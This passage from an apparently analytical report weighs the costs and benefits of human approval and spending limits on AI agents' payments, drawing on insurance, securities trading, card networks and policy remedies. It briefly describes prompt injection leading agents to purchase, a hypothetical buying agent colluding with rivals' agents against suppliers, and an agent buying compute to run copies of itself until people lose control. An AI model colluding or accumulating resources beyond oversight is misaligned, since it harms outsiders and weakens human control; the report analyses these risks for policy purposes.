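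Making approval a condition of cover has the largest effect because approval then keeps the cover valid as well as catching bad payments. Only $300 of the $9,600 gain comes from what the clerk catches. The condition requires only a sign-off, so at p = 0.05% the firm would be about $150 a month better off with a clerk who spends 23 cents' worth of time on each request and catches 5 percent of bad payments than with the careful clerk at $2 a review. The insurer would pay about $520 more in claims.

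An insurer could instead require test results and base the credit on how many planted fake payments the clerk stops. It would have to check that the firm's fakes were realistic.

An insurer might prefer automatic checks because they are easier to verify than a clerk's reviews. At the higher error rate, a check that removes 80 percent of bad payments saves the insurer $7,600 a month, compared with $5,700 for the clerk. With the check in place, the clerk prevents another $1,140 of claims, so the insurer still has reason to pay for her reviews. At the lower rate, she prevents only $114 of claims and costs $200. Insurers that price this risk accurately could therefore require spending limits for all agents but human approval only for the riskier ones.

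### Whether cyber insurers enforced controls

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent. According to CSIS, insurers first sold narrow policies in the late 1990s, then removed digital losses from general policies while a specialist market grew. Major data breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave them enough claims to price the risk, about 20 years after the first policies.

CSIS says insurers' questionnaires became the standard checklist for corporate IT security in the 2010s. But it also describes a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurance largely failed as a regulator. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on security, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, they may also have helped finance the attacks they insured against. CSIS accepts much of this criticism and blames insurers' inability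 to see inside customers' systems.

Both accounts can be right, because a firm can fill in a checklist without doing what it describes. Insurers might easily get firms to say that a person approves an agent's large payments, but find it much harder to learn whether that person reads what they approve.

Competition between insurers doesn't have to produce this result. At p = 0.05%, an insurer that could verify careful approval would save $570 a month in claims on the example firm. It could cut the premium by $300, which more than covers the firm's $170 loss from approving payments, and keep the other $270. An insurer that can't verify approval has no such advantage over one that doesn't require it, and customers will tend to choose whichever policy is less trouble. Software agents are easier to assess in one way than the office networks cyber insurers had to assess, because every payment can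 leave a record of the request, the rule applied and the person who approved it. Insurers would still need customers to share those records.

### Deposits instead of underwriting

Some researchers want agents' providers to put up money in advance. Hu and Chen (2025), in *Insured Agents*, propose decentralized insurance backed by forfeitable collateral. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes a working prototype. A provider promises, for example, that its agent won't pay anyone outside an approved list or exceed a set amount, and locks a deposit in a blockchain contract. Software logs the agent's actions and sends the user signed checkpoints, which let the user detect later changes to the log. If the user reports a broken promise, the provider must hand over the log or lose the dispute automatically. An independent verifier then checks the log, and if the verifier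 confirms the breach, the contract pays the user a fixed sum.

The fixed sum doesn't have to match the loss. A user who could collect $500 for a forbidden $3 payment would have a reason to trick the agent into making one. The prototype's designers accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises even when its user attacks it.

In tests, the system detected at least one violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained any. That rose to 79.8 percent after the researchers made agents record more information, such as users' consent, in a structured form. The system raised false alarms in about 7 percent of runs without violations. With the original records, it detected more than 90 percent of successful prompt injections, but fewer than 20 percent of the runs in which customer-service agents broke their rules.

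For payments, such a system is best at verifying promises that an automatic check could have enforced beforehand. The deposit then guarantees that the provider's check works. It covers a bad payment to an approved supplier only if the payment breaks another recorded rule. A provider could also promise that its agent will never pay more than $1,000 without the user's approval. The verifier can confirm that the user approved the exact payment, but not that she looked at it.

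The researchers haven't worked out how large payouts and deposits should be. A flaw that affects many users at once would also cause the same trouble as in ordinary insurance. In their example, a provider deposits 1 ether, a cryptocurrency, and promises to pay 0.1 ether for each violation. If one bad update made the agent break its promise to a thousand users on the same day, the deposit would cover the first ten, and the rest would have to wait for the provider to add more.

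## Which markets favour full delegation

Even a firm that bears all its agent's losses should give up human approval in some markets. A clerk can usually hold a supplier's invoice for a day at no cost, but an agent that waits a day for approval to bid on an advertising slot will miss it. Markets also differ in how large payments are, how often a buyer can get money back, how easily a person can check a purchase, and how many strangers can reach the agent.

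### When waiting costs more than approval saves

Most of these differences correspond to terms in the break-even rule. Payment size is V, and a better chance of a refund lowers k. If a purchase is easy to check, the reviewer catches more (a higher q) in less time. Exposure to attackers raises p.

Delay needs a small change to the rule, because its cost often grows with the payment. Let c₀ be the cost of the reviewer's time and w the cost of waiting, as a share of the payment. Approval then pays for itself when

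V·(q·p·k·s − w) > c₀.

If w is at least as large as q·p·k·s, approval loses money on payments of every size. For the example firm, q·p·k·s is 0.3 percent of the payment at the higher error rate and 0.03 percent at the lower.

Google gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. Suppose a ticket costs $150 and a fan would pay up to $200. If stopping to ask her means missing one ticket in ten, the delay costs her $5 on average, or 3.3 percent of the price. Even if 0.3 percent of such purchases were bad and she caught them all, approval would save her an average of only 45 cents.

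### Seven markets compared

The ratings below are rough judgments about typical payments, and the last column assumes that the buyer bears most of the loss.

| Market | Usual payment | Cost of waiting | Getting money back | Checking a payment | Exposure to attackers | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and computing | Under a cent to a few dollars | High | Hard on a blockchain | Hard before delivery | High with unknown sellers | Full delegation under a cap |
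| Advertising auctions | Under a cent a view | The whole opportunity | Hard | Almost impossible | Fake viewers | Full delegation under a budget |
| Securities trading | Thousands of dollars | High | Rarely possible | Easy for software | Low for theft | Full delegation under automatic limits |
| Consumer retail | Tens to hundreds of dollars | Usually low | Often possible by credit card | Easy | Moderate | Depends on the purchase |
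| Supplier invoices | Tens to thousands of dollars | Low | Hard | Possible with records | High | Approval of large payments |
| Large bank transfers | $100,000 or more | Usually low | Hard | Possible with a phone call | High | Approval of each payment |
| Cryptocurrency wallets | Anything up to the whole balance | Varies | Almost impossible | Easy to see the amount | Very high if strangers can send requests | Approval above a small cap |

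Payments for data are too small to review one by one, but they can add up. An agent that rents a hundred servers at $3 an hour each and leaves them running over a weekend spends $14,400. A cap would stop it, and a person could decide whether to raise the cap. The market may soon include many more agents. Visa and OpenAI say their joint system could eventually let coding agents buy computing power and other developer services, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

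Advertising allows even less room for approval. At $5 per thousand views, one view costs half a cent, and the auction ends before the page finishes loading. But somebody still has to decide on the campaign. Mastercard plans to let a business authorize an agent to buy services, and Fortune (2026) gives the example of a coffee shop whose agent buys from web and advertising providers for a launch. The owner can't approve the bids, but she can set the budget and read the advertisement before it runs.

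In retail, the right policy depends on the purchase. Reviewing a $200 purchase is barely worthwhile at best, even for a shopper who bears all her own losses. A ticket buyer should delegate even if nobody would refund her, whereas someone ordering a $2,000 sofa loses little by waiting until the evening to approve it.

Firms can usually take days to pay an invoice, so w is close to zero and the ordinary break-even amount applies. The same is true of most large transfers. At the recorded European fraud rate of 0.001 percent, a clerk who catches 60 percent of bad payments prevents an average loss of $6 on a $1 million transfer, three times the cost of her review. The profit is small, but the firm may not survive losing $1 million, and thieves already concentrate on such payments through business email fraud.

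Payments from cryptocurrency wallets are irreversible, and in the cases of Lobstar Wilde and Bankr, the agent also took requests from strangers. The owner can keep most of the money in a wallet the agent can't reach and approve transfers into the agent's wallet, instead of approving every small gift.

The argument that competition forces firms to drop human approval is therefore strongest in auctions and trading, where a firm that waits for a person to approve each purchase can hardly take part. The argument is weak for invoices and transfers, because approval need not delay payment. A wholesaler that reviews its largest invoices the day they arrive and pays them when they fall due gives its rivals no speed advantage.

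### What happened when trading became automatic

Securities trading has the longest record of software spending large sums without a person accepting each order. In traditional stockbroking, a customer's order passed through a broker before it reached an exchange. By 2010 many customers were trading with little or no involvement from their brokers, and software could place more than 1,000 orders a second, the SEC (2010) wrote when it adopted its market access rule. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American stock markets.)

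The orders were large enough to review. The SEC's illustration uses an order for 300 shares at $20, or $6,000. At the example firm's higher error rate, approving that order would prevent an average loss of $18 for $2 of a clerk's time. But at 2.4 minutes each, the firm would need 144,000 clerks to review 1,000 orders a second. It would also lose money on approval if waiting cost more than about 5 cents a share. Prices sometimes move in the firm's favor while it waits, but if a firm is trading on a brief price difference, the difference will usually be gone by the time the order is approved.

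Automatic checks had also become weaker. Some brokers let customers trade directly on an exchange under the broker's identity without filtering their orders, a practice known as "naked" access. The SEC cited an estimate that it made up 38 percent of daily trading volume in US stocks. The share traded without any limits may have been smaller, because some customers may have set their own. Some brokers accepted customers' assurances that they had limits.

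Other brokers refused to offer naked access because of the risk. The SEC warned that without a rule they "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it. The rule, 15c3-5, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market and to block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like errors or duplicates. The broker must generally control the checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule does not require a person to approve orders.

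The SEC put the average cost of software and hardware at $20,500 a year per broker, partly because it believed most affected brokers already complied or nearly did. Two commenters estimated more than $1 million and $2 million a year for firms that had to buy the systems. The SEC also accepted that the checks would slow trading and could reduce its volume.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

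The rule was already in force on August 1, 2012, when Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US stocks, lost control of its order software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old program that no longer kept count of the shares it had bought or sold, so it kept sending orders after filling the customer's request.

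While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, Knight's software made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight made over half of all trades.

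Knight had put a $2 million limit on the account where these positions collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in about one second. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000 by then. This figure is uncertain because the account also held positions from other sources. A limit that low might also have stopped trading on ordinary days.

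Knight's staff had several chances to notice the fault. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that identified it, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that showed no limits and lagged behind events. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly.

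Earlier human approval could still have prevented the loss. The SEC concluded that a second technician's check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. That technician would have reviewed one software change, perhaps for an hour, instead of millions of orders. Firms that delegate payments to AI agents could likewise require a person to approve any change to the agent's software, list of payees or spending limits.

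The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The fine was less than 3 percent of the loss, so the risk of trading losses already gave Knight a far stronger reason to install working limits. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

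The history of trading supports the claim that the need for speed can lead firms to remove human approval. It also gives some support to the claim that law helped keep automatic limits, because the SEC's rule banned a common way of trading without a broker's checks. But the SEC was only predicting that cautious brokers would have to drop their checks, and the ban came before anyone could test that prediction. Most brokers also seem to have already had much of what the rule required, and Knight still lacked a working limit even though the rule applied to it.

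AI purchasing agents will be harder to regulate in this way. Every order for a listed stock passes through a broker or a trading platform, so the SEC knew whom to make responsible for the check, but an agent can pay by card, bank transfer or blockchain. Software can also compare a stock order with the current market price, whereas a consultant's invoice may have no market price to compare it with. Finally, instructions hidden on a web page can cause an agent to make a purchase, a risk that did not apply to Knight's old program, faulty as it was.

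### Which shopping agents ask first

In September 2025, VentureBeat reported that agents typically did not make a purchase without the user's express approval. Most consumer products launched since then still work this way, though payment companies have built ways for agents to buy without the user present.

| Product or standard | Who accepts the purchase |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Instant Checkout (September 2025) | The user confirms each step |
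| Amazon's price-watching tool (in use by Christmas 2025) | The user asks in advance, and the tool buys when the price is low enough |
| Google's AP2, version 0.2 | The user approves the cart, or signs limits in advance |
| Visa's system for OpenAI agents (announced June 2026) | The user decides when to require approval |
| Meta's Muse (September 2026) | The user approves each purchase |
| Shopify's checkout for AI agents (October 2026) | The buyer approves the purchase |
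| ChatGPT Wallet (November 2026) | The user approves each purchase, with pre-approval planned |

OpenAI promised in 2025 that users of Instant Checkout would "explicitly confirm each step", and that each payment token would work only for a specific merchant and amount. Its newer product, ChatGPT Wallet, still requires the user to review the items, the total and the card, then approve with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). The card network issues the token only after this approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the security check on every purchase as a selling point.

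OpenAI does not intend to keep requiring human approval for every purchase. It plans to let users set spending limits and pre-approve certain purchases, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, likewise reports that the goal is to give agents more control. Visa expects a similar path. It told Fortune that at first consumers would still be notified and asked to approve most agent purchases.

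Some shoppers can already let an agent buy without their approval. The Amazon tool that reporters tested for KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* buys a product when its price drops far enough. This suits delegation well, since the user has already chosen the product and a low price may not last. AP2 gives developers sample code for card and x402 purchases with nobody present. By contrast, in October 2026 Shopify added a way for agents to prepare an order that the buyer then approves, as reported in EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026).

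During 2025 and 2026, approval remained the usual default in products for ordinary shoppers, though the option to delegate became more widely available. Meta and OpenAI may have different reasons to change the default later. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*), while OpenAI does not yet take a share of purchases.

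A provider that charges a fee on each sale loses that fee when a user abandons a purchase. Suppose it earns 3 percent on a $200 sale, or $6, and asking for approval loses one good sale in a hundred. Approval then costs the provider an average of 6 cents per purchase. If the provider bore all the losses from bad purchases, a user who caught 57 percent of them would save it between 3 and 34 cents per purchase, so it could gain or lose by asking, depending on the error rate. If it bore only a tenth of the losses, approval would save it less than 4 cents, and it would do better to stop asking.

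### Do customers leave when an agent asks?

Consumers say they are reluctant to let agents pay for them. PYMNTS concluded that people are much more willing to delegate research than an irreversible decision, based on the survey in which 24 percent would let an agent shop and pay. A Visa survey cited by KSL found that 23 percent of American consumers trust generative AI to handle their payments.

Reported behavior is similar. Marketing Brew's *Meta's Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* cites a Feedvisor survey in which more than 15 percent of consumers said they used ChatGPT to research products, but 10 percent said they used it to buy one. DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents.

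These answers suggest that requiring approval would put off only a minority of shoppers for now. Even the 24 percent who would let an agent pay may not mind if it asks first. But the surveys cover consumers in general, not firms that make thousands of payments, and consumers may become less reluctant after using an agent for a year without trouble.

Muse's early growth is some evidence that human approval doesn't keep customers away. Meta says that over a quarter of Muse's 10 million early users shopped with it, and that demand was so strong that Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise its credit limits. In separate data from Sensor Tower, 23 percent of Muse users were still active after 14 days, compared with an average of 16 percent for rivals such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use these products for many things besides shopping, so the difference may have nothing to do with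 how Muse handles payments.

OpenAI's Instant Checkout also required approval, and it did badly enough that OpenAI pulled back from it. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* attributes this to problems such as showing products that were out of stock. It adds that shoppers can easily lose patience before completing an order, so extra confirmations might have hurt. However, regular users of AI answer engines told Forrester in March 2026 that they used them least for buying things, which points to weak demand rather than too many confirmations.

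Sellers impose some of the clearest barriers, which the buyer's approval does not remove. Delta, United and Amazon bar agents from making purchases, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). Amazon blocks Muse even though a person approves each order. OpenAI warns that merchants' fraud software may also decline legitimate purchases by agents, so an order could fail even after the user approves it.

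Trading comes closest to showing that stricter firms lose customers. The SEC wrote that offering faster electronic access could help brokers compete for more customer orders, and that some brokers declined to offer the riskiest kind of access. It did not report how many orders those brokers lost.

None of this evidence directly measures how much business is lost when a buyer or seller requires approval. Comparing Muse with Instant Checkout can't measure it either, because they differ in too many other ways. When OpenAI introduces pre-approval, it could measure the loss by offering the option to a random half of Wallet users and comparing the two groups' completed orders, refunds and disputes. For now, only American ChatGPT Pro subscribers can use the Wallet, and they may be more willing than most people to let an agent spend their money.

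## Whether private incentives alone would keep meaningful limits

Most shopping agents still ask before they buy, but an approval step can remain long after people stop using it to refuse purchases. A limit on an agent's spending is meaningful only if it still lets people refuse payments the agent would otherwise make. Someone must learn of the payment in time, have the authority to stop it and be able to bear the consequences of refusing. A $5,000 cap that a manager enforces meets this standard even if nobody reviews individual payments, but a cap that rises whenever the agent reaches it does not. Approval by a clerk who accepts every payment also fails the standard.

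A firm that cares only about profit will keep a meaningful limit as long as the limit saves it more than it costs. This incentive can be enough when large payments put the firm's own money at risk. It is much weaker when someone else would bear the loss, when the loss would exceed everything the firm owns, or when the payment makes the firm money.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that, while looking for the lowest price, agrees with other buyers' agents that none of them will pay suppliers more than a set amount. The buyer saves money at the suppliers' expense, so it has no financial reason to refuse any of the payments unless competition authorities find out.

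Ordinary mistakes can also hurt outsiders. Suppose each bad $500 payment at the example firm also costs someone outside the firm $500. At p = 0.5%, a $2 review by a clerk who catches 60% of bad payments prevents $3 of losses on average, but the firm would have borne only $1.50 of that. The firm won't do the review because it would lose 50 cents, even though society as a whole would gain $1.

Economists have studied the same problem in computer security. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that private firms may rationally spend less on security than is best for society, because cyberattacks on them also harm others.

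Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains, gives an idea of the size of the gap. Let v be the chance of a security breach, L the loss if one happens, z the amount the firm spends on protection, and S(z, v) the chance of a breach after that spending. The firm's net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)]·L − z.

The model assumes that each extra dollar of protection reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and that spending can bring this chance close to zero but never all the way. The firm should stop spending when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. For two broad classes of S, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best amount, z*, is never more than

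v·L / e ≈ 0.37·v·L,

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Even a firm that bears the whole loss should therefore spend at most about 37 percent of its expected loss on protection, and often much less. Later mathematicians extended the result to many other forms of S, though researchers have also found cases that break the 37 percent rule.

In a later version, Gordon and colleagues added losses to outsiders. If P is the firm's own loss and X is everyone else's, the ceiling on what the firm should spend from society's point of view rises to v·(P + X) / e. The firm has no financial reason to spend the extra amount.

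Suppose that spending z dollars a month on protection cuts the example firm's expected loss at p = 0.5% from $13,150 to $13,150 / (1 + z/1,000). The firm does best by spending about $2,630, or 20 percent of the original expected loss. If outsiders lose as much as the firm does, the best amount for society is about $4,130, or 57 percent more.

Approving every payment costs the firm about one and a half times its expected losses, which is above the 37 percent ceiling. In the model, though, more spending always lowers the risk. That fits human reviewers imperfectly, because a clerk who reviews more payments may get tired and catch less.

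### Losses bigger than the firm

A firm that goes bankrupt can't pay for harm beyond its assets, and its owners usually don't have to make up the difference. Suppose a food company with $1 million in assets lets an agent choose its suppliers. Each year the agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of buying a contaminated batch that does $10 million of harm to customers. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but the owners can expect to lose only $1,000 a year, because they can't lose more than the company's $1 million.

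Having a person approve each new supplier would cost $3,000 a year and halve the risk. That would prevent $5,000 of expected harm but save the owners only $500, so they would be better off not paying for it. A company with $10 million in assets would face the full loss, so it would have reason to pay.

The example firm should pay more than the average loss to avoid a theft that could ruin it, and the food company's owners may feel the same about losing their business. But their fear doesn't increase with harm they would never have to pay for, so a $100 million disaster costs them the same as a $1 million one. A large company could put itself in the same position by running its agent through a subsidiary with few assets.

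### Better agents, fewer approvals

As agents improve, p falls and the break-even amount rises. If p started at 0.5 percent and halved every year, the example firm's break-even amount would rise from $667 to $21,333 in five years, and reviewing a $20,000 payment would no longer be profitable. If the number of payments also doubled every year, the firm would still lose $13,150 a month on average, as much as at the start, but no single payment would be profitable to review.

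Some of this retreat is sensible, since checking an agent that almost never makes a mistake wastes people's time. But a clerk who reviews payments for ordinary errors also protects outsiders against rare disasters, at no cost to them, and they lose that protection when the reviews stop. After five years of halving, each review of a $20,000 payment costs the firm $2 and saves it only $1.88 in ordinary errors, so the firm would stop paying for reviews. Suppose each payment also carries a one-in-10-million chance of doing $50 million of harm to outsiders. If the clerk catches 60 percent of those cases too, each review saves outsiders $3 on average, so society would still benefit from the reviews after the firm had stopped them.

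Better agents may cause fewer disasters as well as fewer duplicate charges, in which case dropping the clerk's approval would remove little protection. But nobody can check this from a few years of records if a disaster happens once in 10 million payments. The clerk might also be poor protection by then. People in the coding tests mostly missed a single dangerous command among routine ones, and a clerk who hasn't seen a bad payment for years could easily miss one too. A hard cap on the agent's total spending doesn't depend on the clerk's attention, but it can't stop a small purchase that does great harm.

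### Payments that make money

A clerk who approves payments for a firm stops the ones the firm would regret. If an agent asks for $20,000 of computing power to run more copies of itself, and the clerk expects it to earn the firm $25,000, she should approve. If the agent reinvests everything each month and keeps earning 25%, it will control a monthly budget of about $291,000 after a year. Every payment will have been profitable, so even a clerk who catches every bad payment would have approved them all.

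Preventing losses therefore differs from keeping people in control, and the break-even rule measures only the losses prevented. Keeping people in control would require a limit on the total money, computing power or authority that agents hold, and the firm would have to give up some profit whenever the limit applied.

Firms have their own reasons to keep some control. An owner would be foolish to give an agent money she could never take back, and a manager may want the option to change direction even while the agent is profitable. But the legal right to cut the agent's budget is of little use if no employee can do the agent's work. Kulveit and colleagues describe this risk, in which firms stop training people for jobs they expect software to take. A firm can test whether its limits are still meaningful by cutting the agent's budget for a week and seeing whether the business keeps running.

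### How card networks got shops to install chip readers

Private companies have sometimes imposed strict controls on one another without a law. In 2011 and 2012, American card networks announced that they would change who paid for counterfeit card fraud in shops, starting on October 1, 2015. Card issuers had generally paid for it. Under the new rule, the shop would pay if the card had a chip but the shop had no terminal to read it. If both the issuer and the shop had adopted chips, or neither had, the issuer would still pay.

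Shops that had not upgraded to chip terminals soon bore more of the fraud losses. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, found that merchants' fraud losses on signature-based purchases in shops rose sixfold. Merchants lost more than $9 per $10,000 of sales when the terminal read the magnetic stripe, but only about two cents when it read the chip. This gap mostly reflects who bore the loss, because issuers generally paid for fraud on chip purchases. A shop with $1 million of annual magnetic-stripe sales would lose over $900 a year by not upgrading.

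The incentive increased chip adoption. According to a later briefing by Hayashi for the Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank, the share of in-person credit and ordinary debit card purchases made with a chip card at a chip-reading terminal rose from under 5 percent in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022.

The effect on fraud is less clear. Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) counts only merchants with chip readers. In the Kansas City Fed briefing, which covers debit cards at all kinds of merchants, the counterfeit rate on networks such as Visa and Mastercard was about $9 per $10,000 in both 2015 and 2021. On the smaller networks that grew out of cash machines, it fell from $3.20 to $1.70. The comparable figure in Australia and France was about 10 cents. Criminals can still damage a fake card's chip so that the terminal falls back on the magnetic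 stripe. Visa's figure may be right for the merchants it counts, but it doesn't show that fraud fell nationwide.

The large American networks also left out the PIN, the closest thing in this case to human approval. In many countries, a cardholder using a chip card must enter a PIN, which protects her if she loses the card. The American networks asked only for a signature, then stopped requiring even that in 2018. On their debit cards, fraud with lost or stolen cards nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021, from $1.60 to $4.50 per $10,000. The networks pushed shops to adopt an automatic check but didn't insist on the PIN, which would have slowed customers down.

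### Whether the networks could do it again

The chip rule worked because a few card networks could bind almost every issuer and shop, and anyone could tell whether a shop had a chip reader. A shop that faced the loss could also avoid it by buying a reader.

Agent payments share some of these conditions. Card networks can still write rules for everyone who uses their cards. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* (2026) reports that since April 2026 Visa's rulebook has required agent transactions to include identity checks and a special payment token. Mastercard's public transaction rules did not yet mention agents. But an agent can bypass the card networks by paying through a bank transfer or a blockchain.

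The current rules also don't put the loss on the company best able to fix the agent. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does, and no network rule makes the provider liable. Chargeflow sells help with payment disputes, so it benefits when merchants worry about them. If its account is right, cardholders have a stronger reason to turn on approval, but providers have little reason to build agents that need less approval.

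A network could copy the chip rule by charging whichever side failed to pass on a record of the customer's instructions. American Express has designed such a record. Once the customer approves the merchant and the maximum price, American Express issues an identifier and a token that let it compare the purchase with what she approved. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the system had no live integrations when American Express published it in October. This rule would be harder to apply than the chip rule, because people can disagree about whether a purchase matched a request but not about whether a shop has a chip reader. Laurence Booth, who runs the payment company Trust Payments, told ABC Money that working out what a customer wanted is still one of the industry's hardest problems.

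### Lenders, auditors, customers and standards

A lender can forbid a firm to make large purchases without the lender's consent, and demand its money back if the firm disobeys. This works because the lender's own money is at risk and its threat is strong. The lender could add limits on AI agents to the same contract. But it wants the loan repaid, so it has no financial reason to stop an agent from underpaying suppliers unless that gets the firm into legal trouble.

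Auditors already look at who may approve a firm's spending. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* advises company lawyers to ask whether approval thresholds, audit trails and the separation of duties (so that no one person controls a whole payment) still work when software starts the payment. It warns that controls built around a person clicking "approve" may need redesigning. Auditors have influence partly because American law requires large listed companies to have their financial controls audited. Small private firms may have no outside auditor, and consumers don't have one.

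Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that in November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework that puts autonomous payment agents in the highest risk tier. Banks may therefore keep tighter limits than other firms, but because of government pressure rather than private incentives.

Shoppers' preferences give companies a private incentive to keep human approval. In a survey of British and American fashion shoppers commissioned by the payment company ACI Worldwide, only 7 percent said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). Mastercard nevertheless launched a product that same week that lets agents buy without asking each time, though shoppers can choose to require approval.

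Customer demand can sustain approval when customers see the request and can switch to another product, as with a shopping agent on a phone. A wholesaler's customers see only its prices, not its purchasing agent's approval requests. Even among shoppers, demand may weaken. ABC Money cites a survey in which 58 percent feared that an agent would buy the wrong item and 60 percent worried about overspending, but both fears may fade as agents make fewer mistakes.

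Fire codes are the most encouraging precedent for private standards. According to CSIS, fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 to write safety codes, and insurers still grade communities on how well they enforce building codes. The insurers paid for fire losses, and inspectors could check buildings in person. But the codes have no legal force until state and local governments adopt them, so the system was never purely private.

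Companies are still competing to set payment standards for agents. *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (Rai, 2026) reports that Nirav Kamdar of Amazon Pay expects no single payment protocol to dominate, while Pramod Mulani of the payments company Juspay expects common frameworks to emerge. Phil Bruno of ACI Worldwide told Fortune that the card companies are in a "land grab" to set standards that could keep agents' purchases on their networks for decades. Such a network has good reason to require identity checks and spending records, which make its payments safer, but less reason to require human approval if a rival offers faster checkout.

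### What each remedy would change

Governments could change these incentives. Strict liability would make a firm pay for the harm its agent causes even if the firm took reasonable care. Compulsory insurance would make sure money is available when the firm can't pay. Required limits would forbid some kinds of spending or delegation. Incident reporting would give everyone better estimates of the risk.

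| Remedy | Incentive it changes | Harm to outsiders | Harm beyond the firm's assets | Profitable growth in what agents control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The firm pays for more of the harm | Covered if victims can prove the cause | Not covered | No effect |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer has reason to demand controls | Covered if the firm is liable | Covered up to the policy limit | No effect |
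| Required limits | The firm can't profit by removing them | Prevented only if the limit blocks the payment | Often smaller | Restricted if the limit covers total resources |
| Incident reporting | Firms, insurers and customers learn the risk | Easier to detect | Easier to estimate | Little effect |

Liability and insurance work best together. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose unless the companies are also liable for them. A company that owes its victims nothing has little to insure. But strict liability alone would barely affect the food company, whose owners can lose only $1 million. If the law also required $10 million of cover, the insurer would expect to pay $10,000 a year in claims without approval of new suppliers and $5,000 with it. If the insurer passed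 on the whole saving, the company would be $2,000 a year better off after paying $3,000 for approval. The insurer would have little reason to offer that discount if it couldn't tell whether staff reviewed suppliers or just clicked a button.

Liability also fails when victims don't know who harmed them. If suppliers discovered only one in five secret agreements between buying agents, a buyer liable for their losses would pay, on average, a fifth of the harm. American antitrust law lets victims claim three times their loss, but the buyer would still pay only 60 percent on average. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, recommend strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and larger punitive damages (payments above the harm done) for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. Three of the seven authors work for a Japanese insurance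 company or its research lab, and insurers would gain from compulsory cover.

Compulsory insurance would be hard to introduce soon. Specialist AI policies have low limits, and CSIS writes that even OpenAI has reportedly been able to buy only about $300 million of cover. It argues that an activity no one can insure is effectively prohibited for many businesses, so a strict insurance requirement could act as a ban. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses. The backstop would make more insurance available, but unless firms paid for it according to their risk, it would shift the largest losses to taxpayers and weaken firms' incentive to prevent them.

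There is a historical case for requiring insurance anyway. Massachusetts made car liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Car insurers later funded the institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. This precedent may apply less well to AI agents, because car insurers had many crashes to learn from.

Incident reporting would supply some of the missing data. CSIS recommends a national AI incident database modeled on aviation's safety reporting system, calls it the cheapest of its four proposals, and says the others depend on it. For agent payments, firms would also have to report how many payments went well, or nobody could calculate p. But reporting doesn't make the firm pay for anyone's loss, and firms might hide mistakes if victims could use the reports in court.

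Required limits are the only one of these remedies that directly restricts profitable spending. They also reduce the pressure from less careful competitors, since a rival under the same rule can't gain by dropping the limit. Their cost depends on which payments the law covers. The example firm would spend a hundred times as much on reviews if the rule covered every payment as it would if the rule covered only those above $10,000. Governments may also set a limit badly or leave it unchanged as agents improve, and people who are legally required to approve payments can easily end up approving them without reviewing them. A limit on agents' total resources would avoid that last problem, but a regulator would have to decide how much to allow for firms as different as a bakery and a bank.

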